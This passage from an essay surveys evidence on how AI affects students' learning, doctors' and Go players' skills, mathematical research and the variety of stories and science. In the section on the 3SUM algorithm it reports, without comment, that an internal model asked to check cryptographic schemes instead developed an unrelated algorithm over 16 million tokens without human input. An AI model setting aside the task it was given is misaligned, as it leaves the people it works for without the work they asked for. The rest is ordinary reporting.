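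An ordinary chatbot can also help students learn. At Middlebury College in the United States, supervised students read about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, some with AI and some without. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that those with AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. The gain lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them. Students chose how to use AI, so these two groups may have differed from the start.

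### Brain recordings and bowel examinations

Adults can lose skills too, or fail to gain them. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays over four months with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. According to Hindustan Times, connectivity in networks associated with attention and memory was up to 55% weaker in the ChatGPT group than in the unaided writers. ChatGPT users also struggled to quote from essays they had just submitted. When they later wrote without AI, their brain activity was still lower. The researchers called this "cognitive debt" in their 2025 paper.

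This evidence falls well short of showing that ChatGPT damages the brain, as is popularly claimed. A brain can do less work during a task without being damaged, as a passenger's does when someone else navigates. The evidence for a lasting effect comes from a final session with only 18 people, in which those who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had been writing unaided used it. The education researchers Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone pointed out that the unaided writers had already practised writing alone three times, while the ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time, so practice alone could explain the difference. The finding about memory is easier to accept, since people rarely remember sentences they didn't compose, but it concerns only those essays, not their ability to write new ones.

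A study of colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera, is more worrying because the doctors were already experts. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The doctors then did some examinations with the AI and some without. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

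The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to spot adenomas. But the study compared different patients at different times, and the clinics did many more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before the AI was introduced. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection, so something other than lost skill had probably changed as well. Doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies would also be unlikely to lose much of their skill in three months. They could have lost the habit of paying close attention, which might come back faster than lost skill.

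### When AI helps and when it harms

Whether AI helps or harms learning depends mainly on whether students still do the part of the work they are meant to learn from. A student loses little by asking a chatbot for the date of a war, but one who asks it which of three causes mattered most skips the reasoning the exercise was meant to teach. The effect also depends on what the student is studying. An engineering student who asks AI to translate a German article still learns what she needs from it, but a student of German who does the same misses the practice in reading German.

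It also matters whether students try a problem before they see the solution. A student who has tried and got stuck knows what she doesn't understand and can use an explanation to fix it, but if she reads the solution first, she may only feel that she could have found it. This is probably why GPT Tutor's hints did no harm while GPT Base's answers did.

Whether students will work this way without supervision depends on their motivation. In a 2025 study by Kestin and colleagues, discussed by Strömberg and colleagues, first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from a well-designed AI tutor than in class. The Chinese teenagers could have used AI in the same way, and about a fifth of the users may have done so. The rest were trying to finish their homework. In the knowledge-collapse model's terms, their effort elasticity was high. A school can't change this just by providing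 a tutor like Khanmigo, because students can easily open an ordinary chatbot instead.

Schools have more control over what they reward. If homework counts towards the final grade, a student who does it honestly may get a lower mark than a classmate who copies from a chatbot. If only unaided work counts, copying homework won't raise a student's grade, and practice becomes worth doing again. Frequent short tests without AI would also show students early on if they had learned less than they thought. Neither the Turkish students' own judgments nor their practice marks revealed this. But schools would have to give up some long essays and projects, or ask students to defend them in person, which takes a lot of teachers' time.

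It isn't clear which students will fall behind. The OECD worries that students with educated parents may get better advice on how to use AI. But in the Chinese study, high-achieving students lost more than others, and between 2022 and 2025, reading scores in OECD countries fell by 20 points among advantaged students and 4 points among disadvantaged ones. Advantaged students use AI more, though nobody has shown that this caused their larger decline. If it did, AI could narrow the gap between the two groups by making advantaged students worse readers, and societies would have fewer people able to catch the mistakes of experts and machines.

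On present evidence, the way most teenagers use AI probably weakens what they can do without it, while AI tutors designed for learning bring small gains in schools and larger ones among people who are keen to learn. These tutors could improve quickly, since many of the trials used models that are already out of date, but better models will also write better essays for students who don't want to write their own.

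### Effects over a whole childhood

No study has followed students for longer than about three years of AI use. The children who started school after ChatGPT's release are still in primary school, so nobody knows how well they will read or reason at 25. Short studies could understate or overstate the lasting harm. The Chinese students' losses in entrance exams kept growing for two years, perhaps because someone who hasn't learned this year's algebra can't follow next year's. But people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and none of these studies tested whether students recovered after they stopped relying on AI.

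Researchers also don't know which losses of skill will matter and which will be worth it, as the loss of memory that came with writing was. Perhaps few adults in 2045 will need to draft a report unaided. They will still need to recognise a bad one, and it is unclear whether anyone can learn to do that without having written many reports. Schools could help answer this by testing whether students who draft with AI become worse at finding errors in other people's drafts as well as at writing their own.

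The trials in Tennessee and Taipei are a starting point for studying lasting effects because they assigned students to tools at random. If researchers kept in touch with those students, they could test them again at 20 and 25. By then, almost everyone in the comparison groups will have used AI elsewhere, so the trials could show the lasting effect of a particular tutor but not the effect of growing up with AI. To study that, researchers would have to rely on rougher comparisons, such as those between countries that let young children use chatbots and countries that don't.

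## Go after AlphaGo and mathematics in 2026

Professional Go players can supply some of the long-term evidence that schools lack. AI has played the game better than any human since 2016, tournament rules stop players from consulting it during a game, and records of professional moves go back decades. Researchers can therefore measure how players' unaided performance changed after AI overtook them. In mathematics, AI began to overtake the experts only in 2026, so the evidence there is months old and consists largely of what mathematicians say.

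### Professional moves before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) assessed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. A program stronger than any human estimated the player's chance of winning after her move and after the move the program would have chosen. If those chances were 47% and 52%, her move was five percentage points worse than the program's. A smaller gap meant a better decision. The program worked through 58 billion hypothetical continuations, about 10,000 for each move.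 To measure novelty, the researchers looked for moves that nobody had played in the same situation in any earlier recorded game.

The quality of professional Go players' decisions had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after AlphaGo's win. Players also made novel moves more often, and those moves were more strongly associated with good decisions than before. Shin and colleagues think AI may have prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones, which would explain part of the improvement.

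The study has no comparison group, because news of AlphaGo's win reached every professional at once. Something else may have helped after 2016, though nothing in the previous 66 years had produced a similar jump. The program's evaluations can also be wrong. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program, and found that KataGo could overlook a slow encirclement of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against it. Such positions are rare in ordinary play, so the estimates are probably sound on average, but professionals who all learned from a single program would also learn its mistakes.

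### Principles, memory and variety

A player can copy an AI's opening without understanding it, and the opening would still count as new under the novelty measure if no professional had played it before. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 professional moves around the release of an AI Go program and found the largest improvement early in the game, when, they note, uncertainty is greatest. Players can also memorize this part of the game most easily, so some of the gain is probably memory.

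Memorization can't explain all of the players' improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that seeing the AI's moves, as players could in AlphaGo's published games, was not enough to improve their decisions. They improved once they could observe its reasoning, through tools that showed the moves it was evaluating and how it predicted the game would continue. These tools also let players test their own ideas and see how the program would counter them. Players often do this after a game, when they have already struggled with the position, whereas many students in the Turkish school experiment simply asked for the answer.

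Shin and colleagues compared each game with past games, which doesn't show whether games from the same period became more alike. If professionals replaced fifty traditional openings with the same five from AI, their games would look new at first even as the range of play shrank. Some convergence did occur. For example, invading the corner very early at the 3-3 point became common after AlphaGo, although teachers used to discourage it. Researchers could measure how far this went by counting how many different openings made up half of all professional games in 2015 and how many do so now.

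### Six months in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. A frequently mentioned problem isn't necessarily deep, but the count shows that AI has solved some problems people cared about.

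Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general claim) made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, although some people had also suspected that AI was mainly good at finding them.

The largest single release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published solutions to 372 problems in more than 700 papers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI had given its AI agents 4,000 problems, so they solved about one in eleven. Each solution took about three hours of computing on average. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the release covered 90 of the 500 leading open problems.

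It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. So AI did more than combine known tricks, at least in that case. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open question about prime numbers.

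Aaronson wrote that month, in a post that Freedom Bunker (2026) quotes, that old questions were getting "straight-up answered, rather than slowly illuminated with a drip-drip-drip of clues". His example was a quantum computing result that Yupan Liu had proved with AI's help. In 2025 it would have been one of the best results of the year in its field. Now proofs were arriving faster than even Aaronson, who follows the subject for a living, could give them attention, and he had to remind himself that this one had happened.

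### Three numbers that sum to zero

One of the AI results shows in detail how experts can absorb a machine's discovery. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that Claude found for two problems that computer scientists had been stuck on for decades.

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. With a million numbers, testing every trio would take more than 10¹⁷ steps. The method students learn takes about n² steps for n numbers, or a trillion in this case. The other problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two towns on a map. The usual method tests each town as a stopover between every pair of others, which takes about n³ steps for n towns.

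Researchers had sped up both methods slightly but had never reduced the exponents 2 and 3, and many came to assume that nobody could. They then used this assumption to explain why other problems were hard, through *reductions*, which turn one problem into another. If a fast method for problem B would give a fast method for 3SUM, and 3SUM has no fast method, then B can't have one either. Over the years they connected many problems with such arguments.

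Claude's algorithm lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. This has no practical use yet. Even if each step took as long as before, an exponent of 1.9992 would save only about 1% of the work for a list of a million numbers, and halving the work would require a list of around 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Each step also takes far longer than before, which the exponent doesn't show. The result matters because it shows that the assumption was false.

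The algorithm fills in selected entries of a large table. Suppose there are N customers, N shops and D products, and the task is to count how many products on a customer's list a shop stocks, but only for certain pairs of customer and shop, say a tenth of them when D is 100. Counting directly takes 100 steps per pair, or 10 × N² in all. A shortcut from 1982 fills in the entire table in roughly N² steps. The new method needs about three-quarters of N² steps, ignoring fixed overhead and assuming N is vastly larger than D.

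The old shortcut splits the table into smaller and smaller problems, like the branches of a tree, and does its multiplications at the tips. Claude's version follows only the branches that lead to wanted entries. With most such shortcuts, this pruning would save little because the wanted entries would need so many different branches. Claude chose one based on an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. With it, many wanted entries share the same tips, so the pruned tree is small enough.

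Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into this table problem to prove that the table problem was hard. When it turned out to be easier than they thought, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems, including one that biologists use to compare RNA structures.

### What the experts added

An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to check and improve some cryptographic schemes. The model developed the algorithm instead, writing 16 million tokens without human input. Anthropic shared the result with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September, and they released their paper in October.

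They kept the core of the algorithm but chose simpler numbers and avoided specialist language so that outsiders could follow it. They replaced one of Claude's steps with reductions that people in the field already knew, which made the connection to earlier work clearer. They left out slightly faster versions that Claude had helped them generate, because these were much more complicated. They extended the method to answer questions that arrive one at a time, and used this to refute three further conjectures in some cases. They also worked out what researchers no longer know. For example, the assumption about 3SUM used to be evidence that finding three points on a straight line takes about n² steps, and that evidence is now gone, although nobody has a faster method.

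Alman and Vassilevska Williams are a good example of people understanding an AI result and building on it, though they used Claude for help with writing, figures and checking details. They were also unusually well prepared. Before Claude's discovery, they had tried a similar approach with different identities and failed, so they knew why the obvious version doesn't work. A student who had never struggled with the problem might have accepted the algorithm without seeing what was clever about it.

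Other mathematicians have built on AI results just as quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model's construction gave n^(1+ε) such pairs, with ε around 10⁻³⁸, according to Aaronson (2026) in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. With 10¹⁰⁰ points, and ignoring constant factors, the first construction has hardly more pairs than points, while Sawin's has about 25 times as many. Within a week, other researchers had adapted the AI's technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

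These cases probably make mathematicians look better at digesting AI solutions than they usually are, since they concern famous problems with experts waiting. If each of OpenAI's 372 solutions took two experts a month to digest, the whole release would take 62 years of expert work. Thousands of mathematicians could share that work, though only a handful may be qualified to work on any one solution. If OpenAI released that many every month, digesting them would occupy 744 experts full time.

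### What a checked proof certifies

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows logically from what has already been established. Authors have to write the proof in Lean's formal language. If Lean accepts it, a mistake in the reasoning is extremely unlikely. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because if a definition is wrong, the proof could be valid but establish a different result. But reading a page or two of definitions is much easier than reading the proof.

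Checks like this are valuable when machines produce proofs faster than people can read them. Hindustan Times reports that only 127 of the problems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean proofs. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, which thezvi notes had no Lean proofs.

Understanding a theorem takes more than having a valid proof. For example, the first four odd numbers, 1, 3, 5 and 7, add up to 16, which is 4², and in general the first n odd numbers add up to n². To prove it, suppose the first n−1 odd numbers add up to (n−1)². The next one is 2n−1, and adding it gives exactly n². The proof is valid, and Lean would accept it, but the result still feels like a coincidence.

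To turn a three-by-three square of coins into a four-by-four one, you add three coins along one side, three along an adjacent side and one in the corner, for a total of seven. Each larger square takes two more coins than the last, so the number added is always odd. Someone who has seen this can ask how many blocks it takes to enlarge a cube (7, then 19, then 37). The formal argument proves the same fact about squares but is less likely to suggest the question about cubes.

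Henry Yuen, a computer scientist at Columbia University, describes the same gap at the frontier of research. An OpenAI proof settled a question he had worked on about how the chance of winning falls when many copies of a quantum game are played at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that he might check the calculations in an afternoon but still not understand why the approach "would've made sense in the first place" or what else the technique could prove.

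The proof of the Riemann hypothesis posed a more extreme version of this problem. Alpöge released it as computer code, which others shortened to 300,000 lines and then to as few as 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Within days, people confirmed that the proof was correct, and leading mathematicians then began trying to understand it. Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* divides the life of a proof into generation, verification and digestion. AI has sped up the first two enormously, but the mathematician Terence Tao calls digestion "subjective and human-paced".

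### More answers and fewer questions

In September 2026, after OpenAI solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter. They warned that AI companies were using open problems to test their models, which could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter. According to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI after the October release, in a statement that Tao shared.

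The letter assumes that much of a hard problem's value comes from people's attempts to solve it. The failed nineteenth-century attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem offer some support, because they helped create algebraic number theory. Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of *Quanta*, makes the same point in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), complaining that AI models "just skip to the end". Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), arguing that the main product of mathematical work was always human understanding, with theorems as a by-product.

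But the 3SUM result raised a page of new questions, and people quickly found uses for the technique in the unit-distance proof. An AI solution can start a line of inquiry if experts study it. The letter's argument is more convincing for solutions that arrive by the hundred with no explanation. The physicist Matt Strassler writes in Planet Musings (2026), a collection of blog posts on mathematics and physics, that most of OpenAI's October papers are long, very hard to read and apparently useless. He fears that tens of thousands more would bring the field to a halt. He also describes a Harvard colleague who used Claude to solve whole new classes of integrals, then found uses for them across many sciences.

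The supply of questions may also suffer because researchers fear that AI will beat them to results. Some no longer list open conjectures at the end of their papers, where AI systems could pick them up, and others publish too early. If this spreads, mathematics will lose part of its knowledge commons, as programming did, but this time because mathematicians who share a good question may lose the chance to answer it. The Royal Society's register once made it safer to publish a finding than to hide it, but nobody has yet built an equivalent for questions.

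### Credit and jobs

Until now, mathematicians' careers have depended on which theorems they could prove and how many, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025). An anonymous tenure-track mathematician explains in Planet Musings why this no longer works. In a month, the writer solved enough open problems with OpenAI's GPT Pro for ten papers this semester. The old rules reward publishing all of them, which the writer thinks is clearly wrong. A paper used to be good evidence that its author understood something difficult, but it no longer is, just as building plans no longer show understanding in Slopworld.

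This writer also doesn't expect explanation to remain a human speciality, because GPT already explains proofs very well. That is a serious objection to proposals to rebuild the profession around exposition. People would still need time to digest even a perfect explanation, but a well-written survey is now weak evidence that its author understands the subject.

Most of the proposed remedies involve testing what people can do in person. The anonymous writer wants to abolish journals and give credit for presenting and discussing results at live workshops. Nicola Gigli, a professor at SISSA in Italy, suggests that hiring committees give candidates a few hours to write an essay or ask them to prepare a lecture on a topic the committee chooses. At a summit at Harvard in October, 32 mathematicians drew up recommendations on reviewing and hiring that departments could adopt immediately. The organisers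 admit these may mean more work for faculty. Schools face the same trade-off when they replace homework with supervised exams.

Disputes over credit have already begun. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic suggested OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work on fluid flow. OpenAI denies this. Silicon Reckoner, in *mathematics is not rational really*, argues that who counts as an author is ultimately a political choice. Gigli expects the question to fade, because a signature will mean little when anyone could have got the result with a few prompts.

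### Training people who won't need to prove anything

A doctoral student in mathematics traditionally spends years on an unsolved problem. Gigli would instead have students study deep existing theories, including results that AI proved. He doesn't worry that this will produce weak mathematicians. He learned all his undergraduate mathematics from books, which gave him a secure base from which to explore. He also thinks there has never been a better time to learn mathematics.

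He may be too optimistic about reading. In schools, students who got solutions from a chatbot overestimated how much they had learned. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could improve Claude's algorithm partly because they had worked on such problems for years without AI that could solve them. Supervisors could preserve some of that experience by giving a student a problem that AI has solved and withholding the solution for six months. The student would get stuck and could later compare her attempt with a working proof. Go professionals do much the same when they play first and consult the program afterwards. But the student would have to resist looking up the answer, and her university would have to give her a degree for work that proved nothing new.

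Nobody can yet say whether students are leaving mathematics. The Week reports widespread fear of a "lost generation" but gives no figures, and the biggest results came after most of this year's students had chosen their courses. Applications for 2027 will be the first real evidence, but they may be hard to interpret because young people are reconsidering many careers at once.

Individual reactions are mixed. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* quotes Kirwin Hampshire, who describes a spiritual crisis and asks whether authors would keep writing if a library already contained every possible book. The physicist Matt von Hippel worries about people who built their identity on being the best, or on having something of their own, and whose friends in other fields won't understand the loss. Lee Sedol reacted similarly, retiring in 2019 and describing AI as an opponent nobody could defeat.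 Gigli admits that he might not choose mathematics if he were in his twenties today, but he thinks the field may attract people who like studying it and dislike the pressure to publish.

Others want to shape the change. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool for someone at his stage of career, and has used it to prove theorems and write software. He thinks the urgent task is to decide what needs protecting before it is irreversibly lost. According to HLF Foundation's *The Mathematician's Essay*, the logician Jeremy Avigad writes that mathematicians should "own" AI instead of fighting it. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Tasmin Chu calls on colleagues to refuse to collaborate with AI companies for the foreseeable future.

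A boycott could deny the companies experts to explain their models' results, but it couldn't stop the models from producing those results, so it might leave mathematics with more of the undigested proofs that the boycotters object to. A boycott is easier to justify as a bargaining tool. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about its October release only after the backlash in September, and it then promised to fund conferences where people could study the results.

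### Where Go stops being a guide

Go and mathematics are unusually well placed to benefit from AI that surpasses people. A player can test an AI's move by playing on, and a mathematician can have Lean check a proof. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia, writes in *Some Notes on AI* that AI agents are generally better at being convincing than at being right, and that formal checking gives mathematics a big advantage in dealing with this. People also take up Go and mathematics because they enjoy them. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) argues that nobody would stay in mathematics without finding the process satisfying. Both fields also have communities that will spend weeks on a single game or proof to understand how it works.

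Yet Go players had an incentive that mathematicians lack. A tournament is like an exam without AI, so a professional who wants to win has to rely on what she has learned. Mathematics rewards finished papers, much as schools reward homework. Until that changes, a young mathematician who tries to understand everything she publishes will fall behind a colleague who doesn't. Spectators also still pay to watch people play Go, and the players can always start another game, whereas once someone proves the Riemann hypothesis, nobody else can be the first to do it.

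Go also has fixed rules and an agreed way to score a game. What a player learned in 2018 is still true, whereas knowledge of a disease or a labour market goes out of date. Go programs can assess whether a move is worth playing, but mathematicians have no program that can assess whether a question is worth asking. If every professional Go player adopted the same opening, the worst result would be duller games, whereas homogenisation in research could do real damage.

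The comparison is even weaker in fields that depend on experiments, and AI does less well at work that is hard to check. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Even a correct theory may fail its early tests. In his interview *Terence Tao*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that Copernicus's model, in which the planets circle the Sun, predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's ancient one. Astronomers who judged it by its predictions alone would have rejected it. More than sixty years later, Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, which made the Sun-centred model the more accurate one.

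## Fiction and science: individual quality and collective variety

Copernicus's theory survived its poor early predictions because a few astronomers kept working on it while most of their colleagues used Ptolemy's. If all of them had consulted the same well-informed adviser in 1560, the adviser would have recommended Ptolemy, and there might have been no alternative for Kepler to improve. More than a billion people now consult a handful of AI systems. Experiments on short stories and records of millions of scientific papers offer some evidence on whether this is making people's work more alike.

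### Ten writers and one suggestion

Suppose ten people each write a story about the sea. Readers score the stories out of 10, and the average is 5. Readers also compare the stories in pairs, 45 in all, and score each pair's difference from 0 (identical) to 100 (nothing in common). The average is 80. An AI assistant then offers all ten writers the same plot, about a lighthouse keeper who gets letters from a drowned sailor. Using the plot raises a story's score by two points, but two stories that both use it differ by only 40.

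| Writers who use the plot | Average quality | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 80 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 80 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 71 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 40 |

Each writer who takes the suggestion raises average quality by the same amount, but the loss of variety grows with each one, because each new story resembles all the earlier ones that used the plot. The second writer lowers the average difference between stories by less than 1 point, and the tenth lowers it by 8. A trial with a few users would therefore miss most of the loss. The tenth writer gains as much from the suggestion as the first, so she has no reason to refuse it.

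Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give the general formula for a large population in which a share x of people use AI:

D = (1−x)²·D_H + 2x(1−x)·D_M + x²·D_A

D is the average difference between two works. D_H is the difference when both are by unaided people, D_A when both are by AI users, and D_M when one is by each. If AI suggests ideas people wouldn't have had, D_M can be larger than D_H, and variety increases when a small share of writers use AI. With D_M at 90 in the example, D would rise from 80 to about 82 if a fifth of writers used AI, but fall to 40 if everyone did.

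### The short-story experiment

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people in Britain each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. The writers were randomly assigned to work without AI, with the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Nobody could copy and paste the ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help.

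Writers with access to one AI-generated idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty than those without AI, and 3.7% higher for "usefulness" (roughly, how publishable the story was). Writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% and 9.0% higher. The gains went mostly to people who had done badly on an earlier creativity test, which asked for ten words as different from one another as possible. With five ideas, they caught up with the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing.

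To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then compared each story with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range. Doshi and Hauser liken the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

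The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because every idea on a given topic came from the same fixed request to GPT-4. Someone who told a chatbot about her own childhood by the sea would probably get a less common plot. But the experiment may also understate the effect, because participants had to write every sentence themselves, and people who paste in whole drafts probably write more similar stories. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which pools results from several experiments, also estimates that working with AI reduced the variety of ideas, by 0.86 standard deviations. That is a large effect, though it rests on only six comparisons from four studies.

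### Rivers of time

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that rival AI models give similar answers, so writers might not restore much variety by choosing different assistants. The researchers collected 26,000 real chatbot requests with no single right answer and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, taking 50 answers per model for each request. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

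Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score much higher even if they make quite different points. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction.

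They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 other models, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. However, the answers about time were among the least varied for the twelve topics they tried. Nobody knows how many people would also have chosen a river, which writers have used as an image of time since Heraclitus.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The most advanced models converged on a generic story that resembled individual human stories but did not capture their range.

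### Getting the variety back

Changing the instructions brings back only part of the variety. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that variety changed little when they told models what to avoid or raised the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success when they told models to write as a poet known for startling images. The embeddings spread out much more, and among answers whose main idea was clear, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

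Mixing models looks more promising. Nguyen and colleagues had people write short stories and explain strange events, such as the stars going out one by one. Unaided people suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a passing cloud and aliens draining the stars' energy. Three sample answers from a single AI model all involved dark matter. When the same model helped everyone, quality rose and variety fell, most steeply when people simply copied its answers. In most settings, more variety remained when five different models playing various characters helped instead. Because the experiment changed the models and characters together, it can't show which mattered more. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied what makes a set of characters diverse.

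Variety also depended on who wrote the final version. When the AI only suggested ideas and people wrote the answers, their explanations were more varied than those of people without AI, and their stories were only slightly less varied. This is more encouraging than Doshi and Hauser's result, perhaps because people could keep asking for new ideas. But Nguyen and colleagues simulated the spread of AI by mixing answers from separate groups, so they didn't observe how people use AI when they can choose.

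A writer who wants one good story has little reason to seek out an unusual assistant, because variety mostly benefits people who read many stories. AI companies could create that variety by changing the assistant's instructions behind the scenes, but they may not if users rate the most typical answers highest.

### AI and the range of scientific topics

In science, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The study used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, about 311,000 papers (0.75%) that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI also became project leaders 1.37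 years sooner.

Hao and colleagues turned the papers into embeddings to compare the range of topics in batches of AI papers and batches of other papers. The range was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Many groups seem to have been working around the same popular results without paying much attention to one another's work. The best explanation Hao and colleagues found for the concentration was that AI methods need a lot of data, so scientists who use them gravitate to questions where data already exists.

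They acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may take up AI sooner and would have published more anyway. The advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison accounts for only some of these differences.

The evidence for narrowing is also more limited than the study's title suggests, because it compares AI papers with other papers. Science as a whole could still be covering a wider range of topics, particularly since AI papers make up less than 1% of the total. Some of the clustering may come from shared vocabulary, since two papers that use neural networks will describe them in similar words. Most of the data predate ChatGPT and concern older pattern-finding methods. Preliminary results since 2023 look similar.

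### When polished prose stops being a good sign

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied AI as a writing tool in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025). They analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. A detection program flagged abstracts that AI had probably helped to write. Compared with similar authors who hadn't used AI, authors' output rose after their first flagged abstract by 36% on arXiv (the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on a biology server and 60% on a social science server.

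AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. Someone having a productive year writes more abstracts, which gives the program more chances to flag one. Kusumegi and colleagues say the apparent date of adoption may depend on productivity. The program can also miss heavily edited AI text.

Kusumegi and colleagues then checked which preprints had appeared in a journal or at a conference. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to get through peer review if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. Busy editors can no longer treat sophisticated writing as a rough sign of careful work. The researchers worry that editors will rely on the author's reputation or university instead, which would hurt the outsiders whom AI has helped.

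The same study found that AI may broaden what scientists read. After Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came from Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. This study and Hao and colleagues' mostly concern different uses of AI, so their findings may not conflict. A biologist can use a chatbot to find an obscure book and still choose her next project because a large dataset is available.

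### More papers than anyone can review

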